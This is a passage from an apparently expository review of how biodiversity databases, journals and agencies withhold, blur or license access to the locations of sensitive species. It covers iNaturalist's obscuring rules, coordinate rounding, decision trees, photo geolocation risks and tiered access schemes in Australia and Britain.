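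North American ash trees showed that a species can be threatened without being at risk from poachers. The Red List had just classed several ash species as threatened because of a beetle that kills nearly all the trees it infests within five years, so iNaturalist hid their locations. Atha (2017), in *Obscuring of Fraxinus*, complained on behalf of a New York plant survey that nobody poaches ash trees and that conservationists badly need to know where they are. Other users agreed, and one of them, Charlie Hohn, replied that the locations of white and black ash were already open again. Volunteers had also begun to hide species that are poached but not very rare. Hohn (2018), in *Obscuring Poached Species*, gives the example of wild ginseng in Vermont.

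iNaturalist now hides a species automatically when disclosing its location on the site would itself threaten it, for example through poaching or disturbance. Any user can flag a species for attention. Curators, who are experienced users with extra powers, then settle the matter along with certain conservation organisations, according to the help text in *Auto Obscuring Critically Endangered organisms?*. Canada is an exception. iNaturalist's *Curator Guide* reports that a steering committee there still works from conservation ranks, and *Can you see it now* describes a Canadian list that took in every species ranked anywhere from rare to uncommon, nationally or in a province.

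Part of the old rule survives even outside Canada. The guide uses green ash as its example of a species that hiding cannot help, yet it tells curators who make a threatened species' locations public to be ready to explain why people are unlikely to exploit it and why the exact location is worth having. The person who wants to publish must therefore make the case, which is the reverse of Chapman's presumption. The reasons aren't always easy to find later. In *Geoprivacy, Obscuring, and Auto Obscure Discussion*, a staff member counts 157,118 conservation statuses on the site and concedes that the flags where users argue about them are not a complete history.

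Changing the rule also left thousands of old settings in place, which someone had to review. In Australia, the site was automatically hiding records of about 2,800 species, several hundred of them only because a user had once misidentified a record. A reviewer at the Atlas of Living Australia began with Tasmania, where, according to *Deobscuring Tasmanian species*, a Red List status was one of two usual reasons for hiding a species, and then reviewed the rest of the country. The reviewer stopped hiding species that were hidden solely because of their Red List status, kept hiding those on official state and territory lists, and did not change any record that an observer had hidden by hand.

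The reviewer had volunteers check the work by publishing the full list of species and inviting the country's most active users to object. From one objection, the reviewer learned that somebody had earlier made Queensland locations public for the greater glider, a gliding marsupial, although the state considers them sensitive. The reviewer hid them again. Public checking takes little effort and catches errors, but a location stays exposed until a volunteer notices the mistake.

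Jonny objected to the newer rule in *Why are some threatened, vulnerable and endangered species' locations being unobscured?*, saying that people could now easily find the nests of ospreys, loggerhead shrikes and bald eagles, but didn't report that anyone had disturbed one. Still, nests are at risk for part of the year, and NBN's seasonal restrictions seem to suit that risk better than iNaturalist's three settings (open, obscured and private).

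### Should authors censor themselves?

Lists don't stop scientists from printing coordinates in a paper. Lindenmayer and Scheele wanted authors to hold these back, and divided species into three levels of risk. For species with high economic value, they thought withholding the location might be the only option, though authors should still tell the relevant government agency what they have found and give legitimate users a way to get the data. Authors could publish a very broad location for species at moderate risk, and everything for species at low risk. Lindenmayer and Scheele also wanted research permits changed so that the locations of endangered species no longer go automatically into public databases.

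They preferred self-censorship because it could begin at once. Journals and databases had different policies, and nobody enforced them consistently. As an example, Lindenmayer told TERN, Australia's national network for ecosystem data, that his daughter had needed about half an hour to find location data for almost 30 of the country's most poachable species (TERN, *Responsible data publishing*).

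Andrew Lowe, Anita Smyth, Ben Sparrow and Glenda Wardle organised the reply in *Science*, "Publish openly but responsibly", and explained it in an article that CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, republished. They argued that threatened species usually suffer because people know too little about them. More than 150 species in New South Wales, for example, had missed out on conservation funding for lack of information about their populations and locations. They saw little evidence that withholding locations would stop determined collectors, who can also get information from clubs, trade websites and social media. They therefore recommended that authors deposit their data in a secure repository.

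Lowe and colleagues' model was AEKOS, TERN's own data portal, which covered almost 100,000 survey sites. AEKOS publishes by default, but its staff flag sensitive data early. They can then mask the location or species name, require the legal owner to approve each release, or withhold the data for up to two years. Lowe and colleagues wrote that similar government policies had kept hundreds of collectable species, such as the Wollemi pine, secure, some for almost a decade. Their co-signatories included senior staff at GBIF and the Atlas of Living Australia, who know the systems well but also have an interest in scientists continuing to supply data.

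The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both would hide a valuable gecko's exact location from the public, and both would share it with a conservation agency. They disagree about where the exact record should be kept. If a scientist keeps it privately and then loses it or retires, nobody can use it to oppose a quarry. Depositing it requires trusting the repository to follow its own policy.

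Neither side offered much evidence on that point. Lowe and colleagues did not explain how they knew that the locations had stayed secret, and Lindenmayer's half-hour search is a serious counterexample if it turned up precise sites. But the search also weakens the case for self-censorship, because withholding a location that anyone can find in half an hour protects nothing. Self-censorship makes most sense for new species and newly found populations, whose locations are not yet available elsewhere. The argument that collectors have other sources also weakens the position of Lowe's side, because masking locations in a repository will not stop collectors who can get them from clubs and social media.

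### A decision tree that counts the benefits

A year later, people from both sides of the debate tried to write a better procedure. Tulloch's coauthors included Smyth and Wardle, who had signed the open-publishing letter, and Ehmke, who had helped Lindenmayer and Scheele answer it. They objected that the 2008 GBIF guide ignored the benefits of publishing. The first step in their decision tree is to determine why anyone would want to go to the location.

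If people want to take the organism, for instance to sell or eat it, the next question in the decision tree is whether publishing its location would increase the risk of decline. If it would not, perhaps because the location is already public or the site is very hard to reach, the scientist should publish without restriction. If it would, the next question is whether protective measures, such as a fence or a legal ban on entry, exist or could exist. Where they work, publication may still be safe.

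Where they don't, the scientist has to hide something, and what to hide depends on whether the data would help reduce the threat. The scientist can publish the exact place without naming the species, so that planners still learn that the site matters, or publish a detailed map of suitable habitat that is built from the exact records but doesn't show them. In the most dangerous cases, the tree recommends hiding both the species and its location and monitoring the population. Pacific groupers, for example, gather in large groups to spawn, which makes them easy to overfish, and 20 species are at risk of extinction if current trends continue. A conservation group shares the spawning sites with researchers who sign confidentiality agreements that restrict publishing maps.

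The same question about protection applies to species that people only want to see. No one knew of a living population of the night parrot, an Australian bird, until 2013. Because the site had no safeguards at the time, the decision tree leads to naming the species but masking the location. In 2016 the Queensland government closed the site and made unlawful entry punishable by imprisonment. Researchers then released the bird's call and data on its habitat, and people using the recording have since found at least three more populations. This success supports publishing the call more than it supports publishing coordinates, because the recording helped people find other populations without leading anyone to the known one.

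The Malaysian *Rafflesia*, a parasitic plant with enormous flowers, also draws tourists, but most of its populations lie outside protected areas and nothing limits the visitors. Planners could use the locations to propose new reserves, so the decision tree leads to publishing the location and hiding the plant's name.

If nobody wants to take or visit the species, the scientist checks for indirect damage before publishing. Visitors may trample the habitat, or a worthless fungus may live on a tree that loggers want, in which case the decision depends on the tree's value. The Vangunu giant rat of the Solomon Islands passes this check. Scientists know it from a single specimen, its forest is remote, and outsiders need permission from landowners and chiefs to enter. The main threat is logging, so publicity might help the local community protect the forest. If nobody can tell whether a species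 is valuable or vulnerable, Tulloch and colleagues recommend restricting the data until better information is available.

They argue that publishing locations can bring large benefits. South Africa published the locations of its coelacanths, rare deep-water fish that live in caves few collectors could reach. The resulting interest helped create marine reserves and a research programme with more than $6 million in government funding. Tulloch told the University of Queensland (2018) that the grassland earless dragon, a small Australian lizard, had gained better protection because published data showed it was at risk. These examples were chosen to support publishing locations, as the gecko example was chosen to support hiding them.

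Chapman's 2020 guide only partly answers the complaint about benefits. It includes the question of whether withholding a location would increase the risk of harm, which covers the timber company's track. NBN's criteria include a similar question, and the 2008 guide drew on earlier British criteria, so the complaint may have been somewhat unfair from the start. But the 2020 guide's questions leave out other benefits of publishing, such as the coelacanth's research money or the new populations that a published record might help someone find. They cover whether a species is safer in some areas, such as conservation zones, but not whether a new fence or warden could make publication safe, which the decision tree includes.

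### Two objections to the tree

Two groups of ecologists replied in 2019. Minderman, Cusack and colleagues, in *Decision trees for data publishing may exacerbate conservation conflict*, pointed out that a tree only works if everyone gives the same answer at each fork. Their example was the hen harrier, a British bird of prey. The law protects it but is hard to enforce, and people still kill harriers on moors managed for grouse shooting. When asked whether protective measures are in place, some people will say yes because the law exists and others will say no because the killing continues, so the tree will lead them to opposite conclusions. If an agency hides the data despite this disagreement, some of those affected may see it as authoritarian and stop cooperating. Minderman and colleagues therefore want a flexible process that involves all the parties from the start.

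Tulloch and colleagues anticipated some of this when they told users to check whether a protective law was enforced in practice. The objection still stands, and it applies equally to Chapman's "on balance". But consultation is also difficult in the harrier's case, because the parties would include people who manage the moors where the killing happens. Discussing who should see nest sites is useful only if the discussion doesn't reveal them. People other than poachers may also misuse a map. Tulloch and colleagues report that Australian landholders rushed to clear vegetation after the government mapped where rare plant communities grew.

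Lunghi, Corti and colleagues had studied European cave salamanders for years when they tested the tree on them in *Consider species specialism when publishing datasets* (2019). Cave tourism and habitat damage threaten these salamanders more than trade does. Following the tree would have meant publishing either the locations without the species' name or a detailed habitat map. Neither would hide where the salamanders live, because anyone who sees the coordinates of a cave within their range can guess what lives in it, and a detailed map of such a narrow habitat is nearly a list of sites.

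Someone using GBIF's checklist might have caught this mistake, because one of its questions is whether people could work out a location by combining sources. NBN has a similar criterion, and its example is the dark bordered beauty, a moth that lives on aspen. A vague record of the moth, combined with an exact map of aspens, may reveal where the moth lives. Scientists who use the decision tree would benefit from adding this question from the older lists.

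### What journals allow

Even a researcher who answers every question well may find that a journal requires the data anyway. Lunghi and colleagues noted in 2019 that several journals required authors to publish the full data set behind a paper. Some journals made exceptions. Lindenmayer and Scheele reported in 2017 that *PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal, exempted endangered species from its data rules, and that *Zootaxa* was already printing some descriptions without locations. Either journal may have changed its policy since then.

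This kind of exemption allows authors to hide a location but does not require them to. The journal therefore leaves the choice to a scientist who may never have seen GBIF's questions and who expects to print coordinates because that is the long-standing custom in taxonomy. Lindenmayer and Scheele asked authors to break that custom.

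## How is a location blurred, and what does blurring protect against?

An author who breaks with that custom must decide what to print instead of the coordinates, and a database must make the same choice for every record it restricts. The options are a vaguer place, a displaced point, the place without the species' name, or a map of where the species could live. Chapman wants the data holder to alter only the copy it sends out, never the stored record, whichever option it uses.

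### Rounding to a grid

Take an invented colony of dwarf succulents at latitude −33.5274, longitude 20.4163, in the dry interior of South Africa's Western Cape. Chapman recommends rounding both numbers, more coarsely for more sensitive species:

| Sensitivity | Rounded to | Published latitude, longitude | Area of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 1 degree, or nothing released | −34, 20 | about 10,200 km² |
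| High | 0.1 degree | −33.5, 20.4 | about 103 km² |
| Medium | 0.01 degree | −33.53, 20.42 | about 1 km² |
| Low | 0.001 degree | −33.527, 20.416 | about 0.01 km² |

Each pair of rounded coordinates stands for a whole cell. Any place between 33.45 and 33.55 degrees south and between 20.35 and 20.45 degrees east becomes −33.5, 20.4. At this latitude, 0.1 degree is about 11.1 kilometres from north to south and 9.3 from east to west, so the cell covers about 103 square kilometres. Dropping a decimal place makes each side of a cell ten times longer and its area a hundred times larger. A museum that blurs locations this way and finds a cell of about one square kilometre too revealing therefore has to use one of about 103 square kilometres.

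The museum chooses a level by considering the strictest first. If even a general locality could endanger the species, it releases nothing, or only a very large area. Otherwise it asks whether coordinates finer than 0.1 degree would expose the species to disturbance or exploitation, and then whether coordinates finer than 0.01 degree would expose it to collection or deliberate damage.

A user who mistakes the cell for a point will look in the wrong place, since the point −34, 20 is about 65 kilometres from the colony. Even −33.5, 20.4 is ambiguous unless the museum explains how it shortened the coordinates. *Manage data about sensitive localities*, a guide for fossil collections, recommends truncating coordinates to a tenth of a degree (cutting off the remaining digits) and advises against rounding. Both methods turn the colony's coordinates into −33.5, 20.4, but after truncation the pair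 stands for the area between 33.5 and 33.6 degrees south and between 20.4 and 20.5 degrees east. A quarter of that cell overlaps the one that rounding gives.

The South African National Biodiversity Institute uses a single level of blurring, a quarter-degree square, which here covers about 640 square kilometres. Chapman considers this harder to apply and warns that it can suggest a precision the data don't have. For example, the centre of the colony's square is −33.625, 20.375, which looks like a location given to the nearest hundred metres.

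Lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so the same rounding offers less protection in northern Europe than in the tropics. At 60 degrees north, a 0.1-degree cell covers about 62 square kilometres, half as much as at the equator. Archaeologists, who have to hide sites from looters, have proposed a grid without this problem. *Employing discrete global grid systems for reproducible data obfuscation* (Caspari, dos Santos Manuel and colleagues, 2024) divides the globe into hexagons of similar size at 36 levels, with cells at each level a third as large as those at the level before. The next size below 96 square kilometres is therefore 32, whereas adding a decimal place to the latitude and longitude would shrink the cell to about one. Chapman still prefers a grid of latitude and longitude, because biologists exchange records in those units and converting from a metric grid loses precision.

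### Regions, cell centres and random points

A holder can also name a region, such as a county or a watershed (the area that drains into one river), instead of giving coordinates. Many of the data holders Chapman surveyed thought this safer than a grid, though that must depend on the size of the county. Naming only a region makes the record less useful for analysis, and boundaries can move. Adding a coordinate for the region causes worse errors, because the midpoint of a large coastal district may place a seashore plant hundreds of kilometres inland. Chapman often prefers to leave the coordinate out. Any coordinate given needs a very large uncertainty radius.

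Some projects publish a representative point instead of exact locations. According to *Quality-checked species records from the German citizen science platform ArtenFinder*, that site gives the centre of a cell five kilometres square. *A year-long camera-trap dataset for assessing spatial occurrence and diel activity* describes a South Korean project with camera traps, which photograph passing animals. It gives one point per study site to avoid exposing the endangered long-tailed goral, a relative of goats.

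iNaturalist publishes a random point. When it began hiding locations in 2011, Ken-ichi told users that it chose a point within five kilometres of the true one. Now, according to iNaturalist's *What is geoprivacy?*, it takes a cell of 0.2 by 0.2 degrees that contains the observation and draws a random point from anywhere inside it. The colony might appear at −33.4318, 20.5527, more than 16 kilometres away. The cell covers about 412 square kilometres at the colony's latitude and about 500 at the equator, roughly the size of the Isle of Man. The site also makes the place name vaguer and in some cases reduces the date to a month.

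The newer method's larger area makes it safer, and so does its use of a fixed cell. If a method displaces each record separately around the true location, many records of one colony will cluster around that location. Records scattered across a fixed cell reveal only the cell, however many there are. Caspari and colleagues argue similarly that nobody can work backwards from one of their hexagons to a site, because the grid does not depend on the data. This is true of the coordinates alone, but a photograph or a note may still reveal the site.

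Some researchers still move points away from their true locations. *Urbanization Drives Habitat Suitability of the Invasive Cuban Knight Anole (Anolis equestris)*, a study of a lizard in Florida, comes with records of sensitive invertebrates that its authors moved at random by up to ten kilometres.

### The argument over random points

Chapman strongly advises against randomisation, which gives a false location that looks exact. A rounded coordinate is still true because the colony is inside the cell. Few of the data holders in Chapman's survey used random points. Respondents thought the method took more work, led to mistakes and made the data less reliable, and some were "aghast" at the idea of faking coordinates. Rounding is also easier for a small museum without programmers.

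In *Sensitive species data* (Rebelo and Iwane, 2018), iNaturalist user Tony Rebelo complained that an embarrassing number of people mistook the random points shown for obscured records for real locations and used them in analyses. He accused the site of giving wrong localities to make its maps look prettier. Tony Iwane replied for iNaturalist that the site clearly marks obscured records. On its maps, a marker with a stem shows a true location and a marker without one shows an obscured location. Someone who downloads a table of coordinates and never looks at the map won't see these markers.

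Displaying records on a map is still a reasonable motive for adding randomness. If a site rounded a hundred orchid records to the same coordinates, they would all appear at a single point. A contributor to *Published article on approaches to reporting sensitive species*, a thread on iNaturalist's forum, says the site essentially generalises each location to a grid box and adds the randomness mostly for display.

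This is fair as long as users read the accuracy figure that comes with the point. iNaturalist sets that figure to the diagonal of the cell, about 29 kilometres for the colony. No two places in the cell are farther apart than that, so a circle of that radius around the random point always includes the colony. But the circle covers about 2,600 square kilometres, more than six times the area of the cell. If iNaturalist published the centre of the cell instead, the circle would need only half the radius and would cover a quarter of the area. The centre is therefore better for analysis than a random point in the cell.

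Moving points can preserve the distances between them better than rounding does. Researchers need accurate distances, but not true locations, to calculate how far an animal walked or how large an area it uses. Rounding to 0.1 degree might put a herd's whole week of movement in one cell. *FAIR^2 Drones* (2026), a proposed standard for wildlife drone data, therefore discusses shifting coordinates systematically. But anyone who recognises a landmark in the footage and works out the shift can then locate every point in the dataset.

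### Hiding the name, or publishing a map

A holder can keep the exact location and hide the species instead, which is one outcome of the decision tree by Tulloch and colleagues. The holder replaces the species name with "restricted", or with the genus or family. With only the family given, the colony would appear at its exact coordinates as an unnamed member of a large family of succulents, which is little help to a collector who wants one species. The word "restricted" could still attract collectors who would take anything rare. Chapman suggests that a survey could also just state how many sensitive species it has left out.

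Some research needs neither the species' names nor their locations. *Reproducibility in ecology and evolution* notes that other scientists can fully repeat certain multi-species analyses if they have the environmental measurements from each site. Those measurements may need rounding too, since a very precise set could match only a few places.

A habitat map hides the recorded locations of a species among other places where it could live. Someone with the exact records fits a species distribution model to them and publishes only the resulting map, in cells as small as ten metres across. The map does not distinguish between places where the species has been recorded, places where it lives unrecorded, and empty places it could colonise. A model fitted to blurred locations would describe conditions several kilometres from the plants, and Tulloch and colleagues consider maps made that way useless.

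How much the map hides depends on how common the habitat is. If it marks 300 square kilometres and the succulent grows in only three of them, a thief still has to search a large area. A map marking four small outcrops would hide as little as a map of the cave salamanders' habitat. South Africa's biodiversity institute therefore includes habitat data in the information it may have to restrict.

### How blurring lengthens a search

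Blurring makes a place slower to find but doesn't make finding it impossible. If a thief can check one square kilometre of stony ground a day, and the colony is equally likely to be anywhere in the cell, the thief will on average find it after searching half the cell. That takes about 52 days in a 0.1-degree cell, 206 days in one of iNaturalist's cells, and half a day in a 0.01-degree cell.

These figures are for a thief who knows nothing about the plant. If the succulent grows only on white quartz gravel, and the gravel covers 2% of the 0.1-degree cell, the thief has to check only about two square kilometres, which takes about a day. The search is also shorter if there are more colonies. With nine scattered at random through the cell, a thief who doesn't know about the gravel reaches the first after about ten days.

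Blurring therefore works best for a species spread thinly across ordinary countryside. It does little to protect a species confined to one recognisable habitat, and almost nothing for the gecko if a map of the district shows only one limestone hill. The journal would then have to conceal the district or leave out the fact that the gecko lives on limestone.

The length of the search also matters only to someone who spends their own time on it or pays others for theirs. A foreign dealer with two nights to spare will not spend 52 days looking, but a buyer who pays local diggers by the plant may not care how long they take.

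### Clues outside the coordinates

Other parts of a record, such as a locality note, a habitat description, the landowner's name or the collector's field number, may narrow the search area, so Chapman tells holders to consider replacing or generalising these in a sensitive record. Another herbarium may also have published the full label of a duplicate specimen. The Atlas of Living Australia and the Brazilian network speciesLink look for duplicates by comparing collector numbers, dates and localities, which could help a holder find an unblurred copy. As of 2020, no system did this worldwide.

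Data holders disagree about whether to restrict the other records a person made on the same trip. Chapman recommends leaving them unrestricted because researchers need them to check data quality. If a museum removes the collector's name and number from the sensitive record, Chapman thinks people without inside knowledge are unlikely to connect it with the others.

iNaturalist is less confident. It warns that people may guess a hidden location from open records that the same user made at a similar time, and recommends not posting such records. It is also changing the site to make this kind of guess harder. When somebody can guess the location of an extremely sensitive observation, it wants the observer contacted and persuaded to edit or delete it. Chapman's advice suits a herbarium's old field notebooks better than a phone app, whose users may photograph twenty plants on one walk.

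### Finding the place in a photograph

Beery and Bondi (2021), in *Can poachers find animals from public camera trap images?*, tested how closely photographs can reveal a camera's location when its exact coordinates are withheld. They tried to locate one of the 100 camera traps at Mpala Research Centre, a Kenyan reserve of about 200 square kilometres, mainly from distinctive landscape features in its pictures. Knowing only the name of the reserve, they narrowed the search to about two square kilometres. When they assumed that coordinates blurred by up to one kilometre had also been published, they narrowed it to 0.26 square kilometres, which they thought a person could cover on foot.

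They picked that camera because its surroundings seemed easy to recognise, and they did not send anyone to look for it, so the result shows that blurring can fail but not how often. PlaNet, the automated geolocation model they tried, did much worse. Its predictions covered large areas across Kenya, Tanzania and South Africa.

Software has improved greatly since then. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 AI models that handle both pictures and text. The models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on images like those posted on social media.

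*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general-purpose models could locate 525 ordinary outdoor photographs, excluding any that showed famous landmarks or directly revealed the location. Google's Gemini-3-Flash, with access to web search, placed 26% of them within one kilometre of the true spot and 58% within 25 kilometres, for about 17 cents each.

It is uncertain how much this threatens a blurred plant record. Shi and colleagues found that vegetation, climate and terrain mostly helped the model to identify the region. Finding the exact spot depended more on small, distinctive details, such as signs, which were among the clues in 69% of the photographs that the model placed within one kilometre. A close-up of a succulent on gravel has no signs. A guess that is right to within 25 kilometres adds little to an iNaturalist record, which in this example already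 narrows the location to a cell of 22 by 19 kilometres.

Combining a blurred location with a geolocation model is probably more dangerous, because the model would have to search only a few hundred square kilometres instead of the whole world. Shi and colleagues did not give their models the blurred location. Zhao (2024), in *Can Poachers Use Image Geolocalization Models to Find Out Sensitive Species Locations*, proposed testing a newer geolocation model on camera-trap pictures, and noted that little or no research had systematically checked whether hidden wildlife locations were safe. Such a test would take little work, since the project that owns the cameras already knows where they are.

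AI companies can train or instruct their models to refuse requests to locate photographs, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that OpenAI and other leading providers use such refusals. But the two commercial models that Shi and colleagues tested, one from Google and one from OpenAI, supplied locations through ordinary paid access.

Photographs can also be edited, but removing the location clues helps only moderately. With the clues removed, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini placed 11% of photographs within one kilometre of their true location, down from 17%. With false clues pointing elsewhere, it placed only 2.5% that closely. In a wildlife record, false clues have the same fault as a random point, and are arguably worse because the photograph is the evidence that the species was there. Beery and Bondi suggest the more honest precaution of placing camera traps so that the horizon and landmarks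 are out of view.

### Labelling an altered record

Darwin Core has two fields in which a holder can tell users that a record is incomplete or blurred. TDWG, which maintains the standard, defines "informationWithheld" in its *Darwin Core Quick Reference Guide* (2023) as information that exists but the holder has not shared in the record. The other field, "dataGeneralizations", describes what the holder did to make the data less specific. The colony's record might have "exact locality withheld to prevent collection" in the first field and "coordinates rounded to 0.1 degree" in the second.

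Chapman also wants the record to state the precision of the published and stored coordinates, and the uncertainty in metres. For the colony, rounding to 0.1 degree gives an uncertainty of about 7,200 metres, the distance from the centre of the cell to a corner. If the museum published the cell's south-west corner instead of its centre, the uncertainty would double.

Both Darwin Core fields take free text, so a program can't reliably tell a small blur from a large one. Finland's national database blurs the locations of sensitive species by anything from one to 100 kilometres, according to *A digital twin for real-time biodiversity forecasting with citizen science data*. Chapman therefore proposed new fields that software could sort and filter, including a yes-or-no field for sensitivity and separate fields for the two precisions.

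Spatial fit measures the change by dividing the published area by the area of the original record. If the botanist's GPS reading was accurate to within 100 metres, the original record is a circle of about 0.031 square kilometres. The 0.01-degree cell contains that circle and is about 33 times as large, so its spatial fit is about 33. For the 0.1-degree cell, it is about 3,300.

A value of 1 means that the published area matches the original exactly. TDWG defines 0 to mean that the published area does not completely contain the original. The colony scores 0 at 0.001 degree because a cell about 100 metres across can't contain a circle 200 metres wide. A random point with too small an uncertainty radius would also score 0, so the measure can be used to detect a badly labelled displacement. If the original is a point with no stated uncertainty, its area is zero and the spatial fit of a blurred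 version is undefined.

Only the holder, who has the exact record, can calculate this number. For everyone else, the most useful part of the label may be the "dataGeneralizations" field, since, according to TDWG, an entry there suggests that better data may be available on request.

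## Who may see the exact locations, and who decides?

Under tiered access, someone who wants the exact record explains why, passes some kind of check, signs an agreement and receives more precise data. Custodians, the institutions that hold the records, carry out that check in very different ways.

### Applying for a licence in New South Wales

New South Wales has published unusually detailed terms of access. Its environment department negotiated internally for five years over its sensitive species policy, and could implement it once the wildlife database, BioNet, became a website with secure logins in 2011, according to Atlas of Living Australia (2023). The department's *BioNet strategic roadmap 2024–29* (NSW DCCEEW, 2025) describes three levels of access. Anyone can use more than 99% of the government-owned data without logging in, and anyone can register to contribute records. Only licensed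 users can see sensitive locations, and the department licenses only professionals who work in research, conservation, environmental assessment or limiting the damage from development.

Suppose a consultant is assessing a route for a road through bushland where several rare plant species grow. She first describes the project to the department in writing. The department can refuse anyone, but according to *Sensitive Species Data Policy* (Andrews, 2009), it generally agrees to requests for environmental assessment, planning or non-commercial science. The consultant then signs a licence. She may use the data only for the road project, may not pass them to anybody else, and may not publish the exact location of a sensitive species in any form. She must also stop using the data after three months, a limit meant to make clients work from current records. It does little for secrecy, because she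 will still know where the plants are after it expires.

What she receives depends on the species. For medium-risk species, she gets the coordinates as the department holds them. For high-risk species, which include the state's threatened orchids, even licensed users normally get blurred coordinates, although Chapman reports that theirs are ten times more precise than the public's. She gets nothing for the Wollemi pine. The department is stricter with its survey data, which list many species for each site. It removes high-risk species from these data, presumably because the exact coordinates of a common shrub would reveal where a nearby orchid grows.

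Some people get exact locations of high-risk species because they have a duty to avoid harming those species. The state forestry agency needs the locations to follow its logging rules. Local councils and the Rural Fire Service receive them for species that fire could harm, and each council sees only its own area. A landowner who applies to log private native forest can also get exact records for that land if the logging code has rules about the species. The landowner needs to know where a nest is to leave a strip of trees around it, though sharing the location seems risky because the landowner may profit from the species not being there. Any other request goes to a manager, who consults the local conservation manager and approves it only in exceptional cases, such as some research studies.

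Freedom-of-information law also lets the department refuse to release threatened species' locations. In Utah, researchers can instead use a public-records request to get protected locations. For *Predicting greater sage‐grouse habitat selection at the southern periphery of their range*, Picardi, Messmer and colleagues used one to get the places where male sage-grouse gather to display, which state law protects. The request was for that study only, and anyone who wants the same data has to file another.

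### Telling a researcher from a collector

GBIF does none of this vetting. The experts it consulted agreed that it was not GBIF's job to identify and authorise users, and that whoever supplies the data must decide who sees the details. Chapman's guide records this conclusion with little argument, but there are good reasons for it. A herbarium in Cape Town is more likely than GBIF's office in Copenhagen to know whether an applicant really works at the local university. The herbarium may also have promised a farmer or a volunteer that it would control who saw the record. Australia's federal policy, *Sensitive Ecological Data* (Australian Government Department of the Environment, 2016), has a similar principle, that the custodian closest to the data should decide whether they are sensitive.

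The experts thought restricting access was technically easy, since systems for passwords and user roles already existed. According to Chapman, the main difficulty is deciding who is asking in good faith. He thinks a guide to best practice can't settle this, and leaves it for others to explore.

Agencies can't see an applicant's intentions, so they mostly ask whether the applicant has work that requires the data. NSW DCCEEW, for example, offers licences to consultants, government agencies, researchers and others who can establish "a bona fide need". A need is much easier to check than good faith, because a project such as a road has a client and a planning file. But the check fails when a dishonest person has a real project, as some of the experts caught poaching in South Africa might have had.

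### Australia's single point of request

A licence from New South Wales covers only the data that New South Wales controls. Someone studying a parrot that crosses state borders used to face a different procedure in each state and territory, and the Atlas of Living Australia acknowledges that it wasn't always clear whom to ask or how. This worked badly after the 2019–20 bushfires, when recovery planners needed exact places and dates from several governments at once.

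About 45% of Australia's biodiversity data is withheld or restricted, according to the Australian Research Data Commons (ARDC), which helps fund research infrastructure. New South Wales calls 99% of its data open, but that figure covers only data that the government owns. Companies, researchers and private conservation groups also hold restricted records. The states may also differ in how much they restrict.

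Between February 2021 and March 2023, the Atlas of Living Australia led a project to bring these custodians together. The federal government and all eight state and territory governments took part. ARDC contributed A$362,250, according to its *Restricted Access Species Data Pathways From Decision Making to Research*. The project produced common rules, a service for requests and a secure workspace.

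The rules are in the National Framework for the Sharing of Restricted Access Species Data, which sets out principles for sharing, clauses that custodians can copy into their legal agreements, and standard methods for altering data before public release. It isn't legally binding. A custodian that adopts it still decides what to restrict and whom to trust, which is probably why so many governments could agree to it. Others have since joined, including NatureMapr, a citizen-science site that signed up in July 2023. AaronClausen (2023) told the site's users in *NatureMapr signs up to RASD* that exact records would now be available on request for legitimate uses.

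A researcher who wants exact records of the parrot fills in one application, using data fields that the custodians have agreed on, and can send it to several custodians at once through the request service. The service forwards the application and logs its progress so the researcher can follow it. Each custodian then makes its own decision and sets its own conditions. Every request also gets a DOI, a permanent identifier like those on journal articles, so later readers can trace the data behind a study.

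The service holds no species data, according to ARDC, although ARDC also refers to a "national aggregated" source on its project page. The Atlas may account for the difference, since some custodians give it their exact records on condition that it shows them only to particular users under a written agreement. According to the Atlas of Living Australia, once a custodian has approved the researcher, she logs in and downloads the records with both the public and restricted versions of the place and date, in separate sets of columns. Comparing the two also lets her check how far the blurring would have misled her.

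ARDC and the Atlas describe the service but don't say how many requests it has handled, how many custodians have refused or how long applicants wait. DEW's *Biological Databases of South Australia* (2023), from that state's environment department, gives one custodian's terms for the requests it receives. Applicants should allow two weeks and pay at least A$119 for staff time, and they generally have to sign a licence. The department can release some datasets only if their owners agree in writing.

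Actual decisions are easier to find in New Zealand, where a repository stores genetic data from native species and Māori guardians decide who may use each dataset. *Aotearoa genomic data repository* (Te Aika, Liggins and colleagues, 2023) reports 15 requests. The guardians had approved eight and rejected four, and three were still pending. Decisions took days to weeks. The numbers are small and concern genetic data rather than locations, but the guardians refused a third of the requests they decided, so they were clearly not approving requests automatically.

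Even with a single form, a request may need several separate approvals. If eight custodians each independently approved nine requests in ten, a researcher who needed all eight would get the full set less than half the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). She would also have to wait for the slowest custodian. The real chances may be better, since custodians who follow the same framework should tend to agree, but we would need published figures to know whether they do.

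### Working on data without taking them away

For the third product, EcoCommons, an Australian platform for ecological modelling, built a password-protected workspace where registered users can display and query exact records but can't download them. A researcher could use it to fit a species distribution model to the parrot's true locations. ARDC calls this a "safe haven" and describes it as a proof of concept, though it also reports that EcoCommons has built the function into its new platform. Of all the arrangements ecologists use, this is the closest to structured access for AI models, although ARDC doesn't make the comparison.

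The workspace protects large datasets better than small ones. A dishonest user who can see a map would need weeks to copy out 30,000 parrot sightings by hand, but could quickly write down the location of an orchid's last colony. Results such as detailed habitat maps may also need checking before they leave the workspace. For the most valuable plants, it would be safer for the custodian to run the model and return only a result that it has checked. eAtlas' *Sensitive Data Access Control Plan* suggests a similar arrangement for data that can never be shared, in which the original team answers new questions or supplies derived products itself.

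### Asking the owner in Britain

Organisations that supply records to the NBN Atlas decide who may see the exact locations, and no central office approves requests. Someone who wants exact locations filters a search to find blurred records, looks up the organisation that supplied them, and emails it a form. In NBN Atlas' *Request Access to Supplied Resolution Form* (2024), applicants give their purpose, the species, datasets, areas and years they want, and the email address of their account. They don't have to prove who they are or where they work, though the organisation may ask for proof. If it agrees to the request, it can give that account access to particular species, areas or whole datasets, according to NBN Trust's *Access Controls*.

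The British network (NBN) uses ten criteria to decide which species to hide, and a panel settles disputes. Its test for whom to trust is much looser. It tells applicants that owners can grant access "if they are happy to do so". That may work well for a county recorder who has known the local botanists for thirty years, but it gives much less help to a small society that receives an email from a stranger.

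The NBN Atlas also handles copies in the opposite way from EcoCommons. Its website doesn't show exact locations even to approved users. NBN Atlas tells them to download a spreadsheet instead, so every approval puts another copy of the locations on somebody's computer.

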